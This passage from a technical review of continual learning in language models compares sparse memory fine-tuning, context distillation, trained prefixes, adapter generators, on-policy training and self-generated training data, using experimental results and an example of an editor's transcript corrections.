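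Full fine-tuning lowered the NaturalQuestions score by 89% and LoRA lowered it by 71%, but sparse memory fine-tuning lowered it by only 11%. Sparse memory fine-tuning also learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods, with an F1 above 0.7 on the TriviaQA questions. However, the ordinary model already knew some of the "new" facts and had little to lose on NaturalQuestions. In runs with learning rates too low to teach it anything, it scored about 0.36 on the TriviaQA questions and 0.14 on NaturalQuestions.

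### 1,824 document chunks

In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the model on documents. They took the Wikipedia pages cited for 100 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and split them into 1,824 chunks of about a paragraph each. Each training batch covered one chunk and contained varied study texts that another method, Active Reading, had generated from that chunk. Because a paragraph contains more information than a single trivia fact, the program updated more slots this time, 10,000 per batch.

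Full fine-tuning and LoRA did much better here than on single facts, and at their best settings they matched sparse memory fine-tuning on the target questions. They still caused more forgetting on the separate tests. Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more varied text, which resembles pretraining more closely than 64 versions of one sentence do.

### How much learning costs in forgetting

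A model forgets less when it is trained more gently, whatever the method, so comparing the methods at one setting each could mislead. Lin and colleagues therefore varied the learning rate for all three methods, the size and strength of the LoRA adapters, and the number of updated memory slots, from 25 to 1,000. For each run they plotted the trivia score against the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With most methods, settings that taught the model more also made it forget more, until harder training lowered both scores. The model learned more for a given amount of forgetting with sparse memory fine-tuning than with the other two methods.

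The researchers then removed parts of the method to test which mattered. Fully fine-tuning the model with the memory layer caused far more forgetting than any of the sparse variants, so the layer doesn't protect against forgetting if all the weights can change. Updating every slot the batch read taught the model about as much as updating the top 500, but caused more forgetting. Choosing slots by raw counts, without the background comparison, also increased forgetting. The gap between the two selection methods grew when only 50 slots could be updated, because poor choices then wasted a larger share of them.

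Using the trivia questions themselves as the background text made forgetting significantly worse, because the formula no longer identified slots that are important for other subjects. NaturalQuestions worked about as well as web text.

### How many slots hold a fact

Training can help the model answer a question only if it changes slots that the model reads when answering it. Lin and colleagues looked for slots that the model read for both the question and every paraphrase of a fact, and typically found 100 to 500. Updating only some of these was often enough. A question about the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* had 169 shared slots, and the model answered correctly after 25 were updated. A question about the first US-born winner of golf's British Open had 193 shared slots, and the model needed updates to 100 of them.

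TF-IDF must be applied before the question arrives, but the slots it selected mostly matched the shared slots, often around the names of people and things. This is encouraging for corrections such as a guest's new employer, where the model can use a name in the transcript to find the right slots.

### The effect of the optimizer

Lin and colleagues first trained every model with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. Sparse memory fine-tuning already caused less forgetting than the other methods, and switching it to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reduced forgetting further.

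They say only that AdamW can interact with sparsity in unexpected ways, but its design suggests how. AdamW divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so a slot that barely affected the prediction can move as far as one that affected it strongly. It also carries momentum from earlier steps and steadily shrinks weights, and either can change a slot whose current gradient is zero.

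SGD did not prevent forgetting in the other two methods. Full fine-tuning with SGD reached at most 0.65 on the trivia questions, by which point its NaturalQuestions score had fallen to 0.01. LoRA with SGD reached 0.58, and its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.09. With AdamW, both methods learned more and forgot more. The main comparison uses the best optimizer for each method, so the choice of optimizer does not explain all of sparse memory fine-tuning's advantage.

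### Adding memory to a finished model

Lin and colleagues pretrained their model with the memory layer in place, which would be expensive for anyone who wants to update an existing model. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan instead took a small open model that was already pretrained, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and replaced three of its MLPs with untrained memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general conversations before teaching it anything new. They report that it then learned new facts with little forgetting, but they show the results only as curves, and the paper gives contradictory descriptions of the training task and of how much data was used to repair the model.

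The same four researchers ran a better-controlled test in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They compared two designs, one that replaced the MLPs with memory layers and one that kept the MLPs and added the memory layers' output to theirs. Each memory layer had 16,384 slots, and a batch could update 512 of them. The training data consisted of 60,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

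They also tried a different ranking rule, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ:

score(i) = p_batch(i) × ln[p_batch(i) / p_background(i)]

The two p terms are the slot's shares of all reads in the new batch and in the background text. A slot that every background batch reads once scores zero under TF-IDF. Under the KL rule, the same slot scores 0.005 × ln 50, or about 0.020, if it receives 0.5% of the reads in the new batch and 0.01% in the background.

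| Method | Medical questions | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Memory replacing MLPs, KL rule | 35.4% | 16.58 | 17.9% |
| Memory added to MLPs, KL rule | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| Memory added to MLPs, TF-IDF rule | 34.6% | 12.77 | 25.5% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

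Adding memory while keeping the MLPs preserved the old abilities well but made the model about 10% larger. This approach learned only about half as much as LoRA, and almost nothing with TF-IDF. The TF-IDF version's score rose to 36.9% when training could also adjust how strongly the memory contributed. These gains are small for a test of 1,000 questions, where chance alone moves a score by about 1.5 points.

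It is also unclear whether sparse updates beat LoRA here. Gupta and colleagues ran LoRA at only one setting, and a gentler one might also have gained 2.5 points with little forgetting. They used AdamW throughout, which can still change a slot after its gradient is zeroed. They acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of sparse updates from that of the earlier training on conversations, which may be why perplexity improved. The result suggests that memory can be added to a finished model, but it is much weaker evidence for sparse memory fine-tuning than Lin and colleagues' comparison.

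### Tables that change during reading, and tables addressed by phrases

Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, combined product keys with test-time training. Their model rewrites slots as it reads, so that a similar query later retrieves what came next in the text. Each token reads eight of the 262,144 slots in a layer, and the base models have about 112 million weights. After training on 4K-token texts, the models could find hidden strings in 128K-token texts. One pass was often not enough, and accuracy was below 10% in some cases, but rereading the text several times raised it above 70%. A large sparse table may therefore hold details that TTT-E2E's updated MLPs lost.

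The models also adapted to new kinds of text as they read them, but had trouble retaining what they had learned from earlier kinds. This may be partly because they write to every slot they read while processing a passage, without checking what else uses those slots. Lin's model had similar trouble when it did the same.

Other work does without learned keys. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, a memory that applies a fixed formula, called a hash, to the last few tokens to find which table rows to read. Different phrases can share a row, so changing the row for one may change the other. *EngramEdit* (2026) avoids this by leaving the table unchanged and storing a separate vector for each phrase it edits. The model adds the vector whenever exactly those tokens appear, and deleting it would undo the edit. This would suit learning the new name of a guest's company,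 but not learning which hesitations are worth keeping, because no fixed phrase marks them.

Such tables have begun to appear in larger models. *NGM* (2026), which builds a similar memory without training, lists LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the 2026 models that use them. Needing a special architecture may therefore be less of an obstacle than it was in 2025, but results from tables with learned keys may not carry over to hashed ones.

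### Facts, habits and six months of corrections

Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning, and they acknowledge that retrieval already handles facts well. They are more interested in abilities such as coding, where a model should learn from its mistakes and it is hard to know which past episode to retrieve. Their ranking rule might hinder learning such abilities, though nobody seems to have tested this. The rule avoids slots that most text uses, and a habit such as cutting filler words may depend on those slots.

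The background counts also stay fixed during training. They protect slots that matter for ordinary web text, but don't specially protect slots that hold the editor's earlier corrections. In the trivia experiment, 1,000 facts at 500 slots each could change at most half of the million slots, and the facts covered many subjects. An editor's corrections concern one show and one house style, so they would probably change the same slots more often. That would help the model replace a rule the editor has reversed, but could damage rules that still apply.

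Trivia questions also do little to test whether a model can use what it has stored. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this on a model without memory layers. They taught it twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled, and asked questions like whether a vessel made of that metal could hold liquid nitrogen. The model correctly answered 1% of questions about earlier facts when they taught every fact by repeating one statement, and 46% when they used 24 varied examples per fact. Lin and colleagues used paraphrases throughout, which probably helped all their methods, but their trivia test would not have shown whether a model could reason from a new fact.

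The comparisons also leave out replay. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, tested replay with a model that was not allowed to keep any old examples. After learning 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence, the model remembered 1.2% of them with plain fine-tuning and at most 8.1% with any single remedy. It remembered 34.9% when they combined replay of examples the model had generated itself with two kinds of penalty and a series of merged LoRA adapters. None of the 90 combinations they searched included a memory layer, so it remains unknown how sparse updates would do over that many tasks, or whether replay would improve them.

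Jessy Lin has since founded a company, also called Engram, with Dan Biderman, who led the study of how much LoRA learns and forgets. The company trains a separate model for each team of users. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin listed sparse architectures, LoRA and trained prefixes among the options, and said the methods themselves do not distinguish between facts and skills. Asked what a breakthrough would look like, Lin described an intern that people can teach over time and that actually gets better, and said everyone was still waiting to see one.

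## Distilling context into weights

Sparse memory fine-tuning restricts which weights an update can change, while context distillation determines which answers the update should train the model to give. A language model usually makes good use of a text in its context window, so context distillation trains it to answer the same way without the text.

### Teacher and student

The teacher and the student start out as the same model. The teacher reads a text c and then a question x, while the student reads only x. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the KL divergence between their answers:

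loss = Σ_y p_teacher(y | x, c) × ln[p_teacher(y | x, c) / p_student(y | x)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and training averages the loss over many questions. The loss is zero when the student, without the text, gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does with the text.

Suppose c is an editor's note that a guest's company, Northfield, is now called Calder, and x asks where the guest works.

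| Answer | Teacher, with the note | Student before training | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Northfield | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Loss | | 3.20 | 0.23 |

Distillation pushes each answer up or down in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. At the start, this difference is +0.88 for Calder and −0.82 for Northfield. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answer "Calder" would push its probability towards 1. Distillation stops at 0.90, the teacher's probability, so the student learns the teacher's uncertainty as well as its answer.

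A single question is poor training data, because the student might learn to answer "Calder" whenever anyone asks about an employer. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) recommends training on many questions about the same text. A language model usually writes these questions.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation as a way to give a model the effect of a long prompt about being helpful and honest without using up space in its context window. It suggested that repeated distillation might one day give a model something like a long-term memory. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) used the method to train a student model to give final answers directly, after a teacher model had worked them out step by step.

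### Why training on the text itself is not enough

Fine-tuning the model on the note would be simpler, but *A General Language Assistant* points out that this makes the model more likely to write texts like the note, whereas putting the note in the prompt makes the model use it when answering.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either through fine-tuning or in its context window, then tested it on conclusions that followed from them. One dataset describes fictional celebrities, and the model had to pick the right name for a description. For the celebrities in the test, the dataset always gives the name before the description. The model scored close to 100% with the dataset in context and close to zero after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. The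 fine-tuned model always chose a wrong name it had seen at the end of a sentence in training.

The gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning was smaller in a larger dataset, where Lampinen and colleagues described 110 categories of animals and objects in nonsense words so the model could not draw on what it already knew. Fine-tuning gave some correct reversals, probably because related facts supported the same conclusion. In-context learning still did better on reversals and on chains of two facts. Neither method did well when the only fact in the training text about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

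Lampinen and colleagues then put the training data in a model's context and had it write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset matched in-context learning on the celebrities and often beat it on the nonsense categories. So the weights can store these conclusions, but training on the facts alone doesn't reliably put them there. An assistant trained only on the sentence "Northfield is now called Calder" might complete it perfectly but still be unable to answer what Calder used to be called.

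### The comparison with sleep

*New News* (2025) takes a similar approach and likens it to how the brain consolidates memories. A model reads a news item, paraphrases it, explains it or writes questions and answers about it, and then trains on what it wrote. Training on questions and answers worked best.

In this comparison, the context window corresponds to the hippocampus, which learns fast, and the weights correspond to the neocortex, which learns slowly. Distillation moves material from the context window into the weights while the model is not serving anyone, and a company could run it at night, when few people use its models.

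Unlike a sleeping brain, which has only its own memory of the day, a distillation program still has the exact text and can generate thousands of new questions about it. In the common account of sleep, replay also protects old memories by mixing them with new ones. The distillation loss covers only questions about the new text, so older knowledge has to be protected in some other way, such as by replaying old data. And a developer usually decides which texts are worth keeping, while the brain has to make that choice itself.

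### Distilling into the model's weights

The most direct version, often called prompt distillation, trains the model's own weights or a LoRA adapter. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) uses prompt distillation to teach a model facts from raw documents without using a larger model.

Charakorn and colleagues distilled short passages into LoRA adapters for Gemma 2 2B, one adapter per passage, and measured performance as a share of the model's score with the passage in context. Training on 20 generated questions took about two minutes per passage and reached 51%. With 100 questions, it took more than ten minutes and reached 65%. Training on the test question itself took nine seconds and reached 99%. Nobody can do that in practice, but it shows that the adapter could store the answer and that the difficulty is covering the questions people will ask later.

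### Cartridges, a trained prefix

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replace the keys and values that attention stores for a text with a much shorter set, called a cartridge. They train the cartridge directly and keep all the model's weights frozen. A cartridge with 2,048 entries takes up as much memory as a prompt of 2,048 tokens, even if it represents a text of several hundred thousand tokens.

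A cartridge trained to predict the text itself memorized it almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the full store, but the model then did poorly on other kinds of question about the text. The researchers therefore developed a procedure they call self-study. It splits the text into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens, and the model generates a conversation with itself about each one. General instructions, such as to summarize the chunk or suggest a use for it, keep the conversations varied. Training then adjusts the cartridge so that the model predicts each conversation as it would with the chunk in its context window.

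The results depend on both the conversations and the distillation loss. One test used a textbook on the Kalamang language and scored translations by how many short character sequences they shared with the correct ones. Varying the instructions used to generate the conversations raised the score from 24.1 to 32.0. In a separate comparison, training on the same conversations scored 33.5 with distillation and 24.9 with next-token prediction.

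Across the benchmarks, cartridges performed as well as putting the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory, which let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The complete Kalamang textbook has 484,000 tokens, more than the 128,000 that fit in Llama 8B's context window. With a cartridge trained on the whole textbook, the model scored 11 points higher than it did with as much of the text as would fit. Eyuboglu and colleagues could also join two cartridges, each trained on a different company's annual report, and ask questions that needed both.

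Cartridges are a borderline case of learning in weights. The network itself doesn't change, but gradient descent produces the prefix, which outlasts the session. Leaving the network unchanged seems to protect its existing knowledge. When a LoRA adapter trained the same way grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of similar sizes, the score fell only to 54.3%.

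The main drawback is the training time. Training a cartridge to work as well as the full text took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips for Llama 8B. That is reasonable for a legal archive that many people consult, but a lot for one editor's forty corrections a week.

### Generating an adapter in one pass

An adapter generator, or hypernetwork, is a second network that developers train in advance on a large number of texts. This training takes a lot of compute, but the generator can then turn a new text into a LoRA adapter in a single forward pass, without gradient steps. The generator is hard to build because, as *SHINE* (2026) notes, it has to understand the text and also output weights for every layer of the model.

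Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adapter*, designed one for text that arrives in chunks:

S_t = S_(t−1) + A_2 H_tᵀ H_t B_1

adapter = A_1 × norm(S_t) × B_2

H_t holds the frozen model's internal activity on chunk t, and the generator learns the matrices A and B. S_t is a running total that stays the same size however much text arrives, and norm keeps the adapter's effect from exploding or vanishing. The generator has about 500 million weights and produces adapters with 32 million. It learns by building an adapter from a passage, then using that adapter to reproduce the passage and predict the text that follows.

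On questions about up to 32,000 tokens of news articles, this raised the F1 score to 31.5, from 19.5 with fine-tuning. In conversations with a user, the adapter was competitive at recalling personal details and used a quarter of the computation and memory needed to reread the whole history. But the running total has no forgetting gate like the one in Titans, so if the editor reversed a rule in the fifth month, both the old rule and its reversal would remain in the total.

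Text-to-LoRA (2025) generates an adapter from a short description of a task instead of a document. According to *LatentSkill* (2026), it uses one MLP, which takes the description and a label for the part of the layer to adapt, along with a label for the layer itself. Charakorn and colleagues, who include its developers, gave it passages to remember. It produced adapters instantly but retained little, and they attribute the poor retention to its narrow training data.

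Their newer system, Doc-to-LoRA, trains the generator with the distillation loss itself. The frozen model reads the document, and the generator, which has 309 million weights, turns the activity in each layer into a small adapter. For long documents, the generator produces one adapter per chunk, and the system stacks these into a larger one. The table shows results on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, relative to the model's score with the articles in context.

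| Method | Relative score | Time to update |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1% | 40 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7% | 0.2 seconds |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 seconds |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 seconds |

Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation to outperform Doc-to-LoRA when given hundreds or thousands of questions per text, but it would then take far longer. They also say Doc-to-LoRA may have learned to respond to every later question as if it were about the document. That would be a problem for an assistant that also has to translate quotations and do arithmetic.

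In a separate test, a version of Doc-to-LoRA trained on texts of at most 256 tokens recalled a four-digit number hidden in 40,000 tokens of text with almost perfect accuracy. That text was five times as long as the base model's context window. TTT-E2E failed a similar test, but the Doc-to-LoRA generator had been trained on this task and so had learned to store such numbers.

*vSFT* (2026) comes closest to the editor's situation. It uses a generator to repeatedly update an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's comments. The paper points out that a user can store and edit such adapters as text and generate the weights only when needed. An editor could delete a reversed rule and rebuild the adapter.

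In that arrangement, though, the lasting memory is again a text file. Context distillation trains the student towards what the teacher can do with the text, so we shouldn't expect it to add much that the teacher would miss. It would help with notes that the model can use but can't fit in its context, and less with choosing clips. The editor's taste may show only across hundreds of examples, and a teacher that processes one chunk at a time gets only a few.

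*When Context Returns* (2026) reports that putting the original text back in the context after distillation can make the student model get questions wrong that it answered correctly without the text. Charakorn and colleagues saw the opposite on two sets of long documents, where giving the model the text again with the adapter on slightly improved its answers.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

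Distillation on conversations that the teacher wrote trains the student on text it would not have written itself, which is also a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning. In on-policy training, such as reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own answers.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on example answers across dozens of settings. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

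They argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers move, measured as the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. Suppose a model gives one acceptable rewording of a sentence a probability of 0.6, another acceptable one 0.1, and bad ones a total of 0.3. Training on only the acceptable samples from the model raises the first two probabilities to 0.86 and 0.14. The divergence of the new answers from the old is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36. If the model is instead fine-tuned on data that contains only the second rewording, that rewording's probability moves towards 1, and the divergence approaches ln(1/0.1), or 2.3. Both models now write acceptable sentences, but the fine-tuned one has moved much further from the original.

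The researchers tested this on a small network that learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and could answer with any digit of the right parity. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognizing clothes, while the change in the weights, scaled by the Fisher information that elastic weight consolidation uses, accounted for 58%. In the language models, where the measurements were noisier, the divergence accounted for 71%.

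A further experiment makes it unlikely that this is only a correlation. The researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the small network closest to its original answers. When they fine-tuned it on those labels, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Nobody has explained why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities or tested the result on frontier models.

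The account also implies that on-policy training has a limited benefit for the editor. It keeps the model close to the original when many answers are acceptable, because the model can settle on those it already prefers. House style often rules out most answers. If the editor wants the rewording that started at 0.1, the model has to change just as much under any training method.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven image question-answering tasks in sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on the first task dropped from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the sequence. With reinforcement learning, it fell from a peak of 95.6% to 93.0%. The model's score on a hard general test fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after supervised fine-tuning, but was 48.3% after reinforcement learning. In a shorter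 sequence with a smaller model, reinforcement learning also caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning with 25% replay.

Some of this difference probably arises because the reinforcement learning was gentler. Fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high, and the models trained with reinforcement learning learned less on some tasks. On questions about medical images, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 21.8% to 62.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it only to 41.3%.

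The two groups also explain the result differently. Lai and colleagues note that their main method skips the update when all the model's attempts at a question earn the same reward, so it leaves alone whatever the model already does reliably or cannot do at all. Shenfeld and colleagues describe Lai's group as crediting the penalty on wrong answers. They found that a method that learned only from the model's correct answers forgot about as little as full reinforcement learning did, which contradicts that explanation. Skipping updates would also keep a model's answers close to the original model's, so the explanation Lai and colleagues now give is compatible with the KL account.

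### Restoring what fine-tuning damaged

On-policy distillation gives a model feedback on every token it writes, while reinforcement learning gives feedback once per attempt and cannot reward a fact the model never states. In distillation, the student model writes an answer, and the teacher model then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, compares this to having a chess coach grade every move, and reinforcement learning to being told only who won.

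The company tested whether the method could help a model keep learning after release. It trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, then measured how well the model knew them and how well it followed instructions.

| Model | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
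| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the last step, the original model served as the teacher on ordinary chat requests unrelated to the documents. This recovered most of the lost ability, and the model's score on company knowledge also rose. Thinking Machines suggests alternating between learning new material and recovering lost ability for as long as the model is in use, though the experiment covers one such cycle.

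The new knowledge itself came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the Calder example suggests why. This version of on-policy distillation scores only the tokens that the student generated. An untrained student would generate "Calder" in about one answer in fifty, so the teacher could rarely give it a high score. If the name were completely new, the student would almost never generate it.

Developers now widely use on-policy distillation before releasing a model. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialized teacher models.

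### Self-distillation from demonstrations

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) combines on-policy training with context distillation. For each question, the teacher is the same model with an expert's answer in its context and an instruction to respond in its own words. The student answers without seeing the expert's answer, and training moves its predictions at each token towards the teacher's. The comparison covers the whole vocabulary, so the teacher can raise the student's probability of "Calder" even when the student has written "Northfield".

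The method needs a teacher that can learn from a demonstration while staying close to how the model normally writes. On a test of choosing software tools, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 42% of the time without a demonstration and every time with one. The teacher's answers diverged from the original model's by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

To test whether a model could learn new facts, the researchers used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The model answered 9% of questions fully correctly after next-token training on the articles, 80% after fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 89% after self-distillation. The original model scored 91% with the right article in its context. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, the fine-tuned model again scored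 80%, while the self-distilled model scored 98%. This is some of the best evidence that a model can use knowledge stored in its weights without relying on the wording it was trained on.

The researchers also trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical reasoning in turn. With self-distillation, it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell as soon as training on the next began. The sequence has only three tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that some loss of older abilities remains.

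Self-distillation takes about four times as long as fine-tuning, because the student has to generate answers during training. It also depends on the model's ability to learn in context. On the science questions, it scored lower than fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, but 4 points higher with 7 billion and 7 points higher with 14 billion. That trend is encouraging for frontier models, which are much better at learning in context.

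For the transcript assistant, each corrected passage could serve as a demonstration. But the experiments used only expert answers. An editor's markup contains typos and changes of mind, so it is closer to the noisy demonstrations and ordinary user conversations that Shenfeld and colleagues leave to future work.

### When the student becomes the next teacher

Small errors could build up over 26 weekly updates, or six months. If each update preserved 98% of what the model had learned from earlier ones, about 60% of what it learned in the first week would remain at the end.

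Thinking Machines found that training a model on its own unaltered answers can make it worse. The company had Qwen3-32B answer a set of chat requests, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. On average there was nothing to learn, since the answers already matched the model's behaviour, but it got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company thinks this probably happens because each small batch differs from the average by chance, and the gradient step follows that difference. Each step would change the model slightly, so the remaining answers would no longer quite match its behaviour and the errors would accumulate. The feedback loop in the test-time training experiments of Luo, Li and Ghanem did similar damage.

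A teacher with fixed weights prevents this drift because it always pulls the student back toward the same behavior. But a teacher fixed in January lacks the corrections made in March, and would train the student away from them wherever they affect its answers. Shenfeld and colleagues instead use a running average of the student's recent weights as the teacher. This average incorporates new corrections, but it can also incorporate the student's mistakes.

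In one mild case, a teacher passed on a bad habit to its student. The teacher, which was given a text, sometimes began its answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", and the student learned to do the same although it was given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. A misread correction would be harder to catch. If the teacher takes Calder to be the guest's surname, the student learns that as a fact, and next week's teacher starts with the error already in its weights.

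Adapter generators can prevent one week's mistake from affecting the next week's adapter by starting again from the same frozen model and the original notes each time. But somebody has to keep all the notes, and the system has to reread them at every update.

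## Models that write their own training data

Training a model on the unmodified text of a passage teaches it little of what the passage says. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on single Wikipedia passages, which raised its accuracy on questions about them only from 32.7% to 33.5%. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B on a small collection of articles and books, which made it answer questions about them worse than before.

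Lampinen and colleagues got better results by having a model write rephrasings of its training data and inferences from it, then fine-tuning on these along with the original data. Other groups have done this on a much larger scale. One method, SEAL, also trains the model to write more useful training texts.

### Synthetic continued pretraining

Pretraining data contains a well-known fact in hundreds or thousands of different wordings, but a private document may state a fact only once. Yang and colleagues at Stanford add variety with a method called EntiGraph. A language model first lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes a text about how each pair and each group of three relate in that document. A document with 30 such entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so it can yield thousands of different texts.

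The researchers started with 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 455 million tokens of text from them. They trained Llama 3 8B on the generated text twice, mixing in some general pretraining data. The model's accuracy on four-choice questions about the source texts, answered without access to them, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model scored 60.4% when it could retrieve passages from the source texts, so training gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. The trained model with retrieval scored 62.6%. Plain rephrasing improved accuracy much more slowly as the amount of text grew.

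It may seem odd that rewriting helps when it adds no new facts. Suppose a document mentions in one place that Ana works at Northfield, and in another that Northfield is now called Calder. A model can memorize both sentences without ever connecting Ana to Calder, but a text about Ana and Calder has to state the connection. Yang and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this. Each generated text picks two entities at random and, if a chain of stated relations joins them, writes the missing link down. The share of all possible relations that the model knows after t texts is then roughly

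known(t) = p + C · (1 − Σ μ_k · (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share that the document states outright, and C limits how much deduction can add. The chance that one more text fills a gap of type k is a_k, and μ_k is the proportion of gaps of that type. If each text had a 1% chance of filling any given gap, 63% of the gaps would be filled after 100 texts and 87% after 200. The returns diminish, and rewriting never adds anything that doesn't follow from the document. A curve of this form closely fits the measured accuracy.

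In the doctoral dissertation *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang (2026) raises the possibility that Llama 3 8B, in the earlier work, learned partly from GPT-4, a much stronger model, and not only from the books. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the books, lower than the trained Llama, so Llama can't have learned only what GPT-4 already knew. But GPT-4 had access to the books as it wrote, and may have drawn inferences that Llama would have missed.

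A follow-up in the dissertation rules out help from a stronger teacher model. A model learns to write one document from another, using pairs of related documents in its own pretraining data, then generates new documents to train on. A model with 3 billion weights gained about 43% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much unique text would have brought, and one with 6 billion weights gained about 58%. The method gets more out of pretraining, though, and the experiments don't test learning after release.

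### Active Reading

Active Reading, which supplied the study texts for the sparse memory experiments, lets the model decide how to study each document, whereas EntiGraph treats every document the same way. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model in two stages. The model first proposes strategies for the document, such as putting historical events on a timeline or linking a new fact to something it already knows. It then applies each strategy separately to produce training text. In one version, the prompt also specifies the kind of test to prepare for, such as a trivia competition, and the model starts by generating questions the test might include.

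Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 obscure questions. Each text-generating method produced about 4 billion words.

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading, told what kind of test to expect | 66.3% |
| None, but with the right article in context | 65.9% |

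Matching a model that has the article in its context is a strong result for facts. On questions about company filings, Active Reading raised accuracy to 26.8%, from 10.5% with repetition, but the original model scored 44.4% with the filings in its context. Lin and colleagues conclude that having the text in context still works better when a question requires further reasoning.

Variety in the generated text seems to matter more than how many of the test answers it contains. The generated questions and answers contained more of the test answers than the Active Reading texts did, but the model learned more from the Active Reading texts, which were less repetitive.

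The 8B model also learned more from its own texts than from ones written by a 70B model, scoring 66.3% with its own and 62.3% with the larger model's. The 70B model also did better with its own texts than with the 8B model's. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may learn best from text close to what it already understands, but they did not test this.

When the researchers added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles, the model's accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. A higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pretraining text restored it, even though the model took no more training steps on the relevant articles. Mixing in pretraining text, known as replay, is usually done to protect old knowledge, but here it also helped with the new facts, and the researchers don't know why.

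They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting model, with 8 billion weights, scored 23.5%, up from 7.3%, on SimpleQA, the full test from which they had taken their questions. That nearly matched DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

### How SEAL rewards a useful self-edit

SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues at MIT released in June 2025, trains the model to write better study material, which EntiGraph and Active Reading do not do. The model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, which is training data for its own next update. In the main experiments, the self-edit is a list of implications of the passage. SEAL trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list, then asks the updated model questions about the passage without showing it. The self-edit's reward is the accuracy of the answers.

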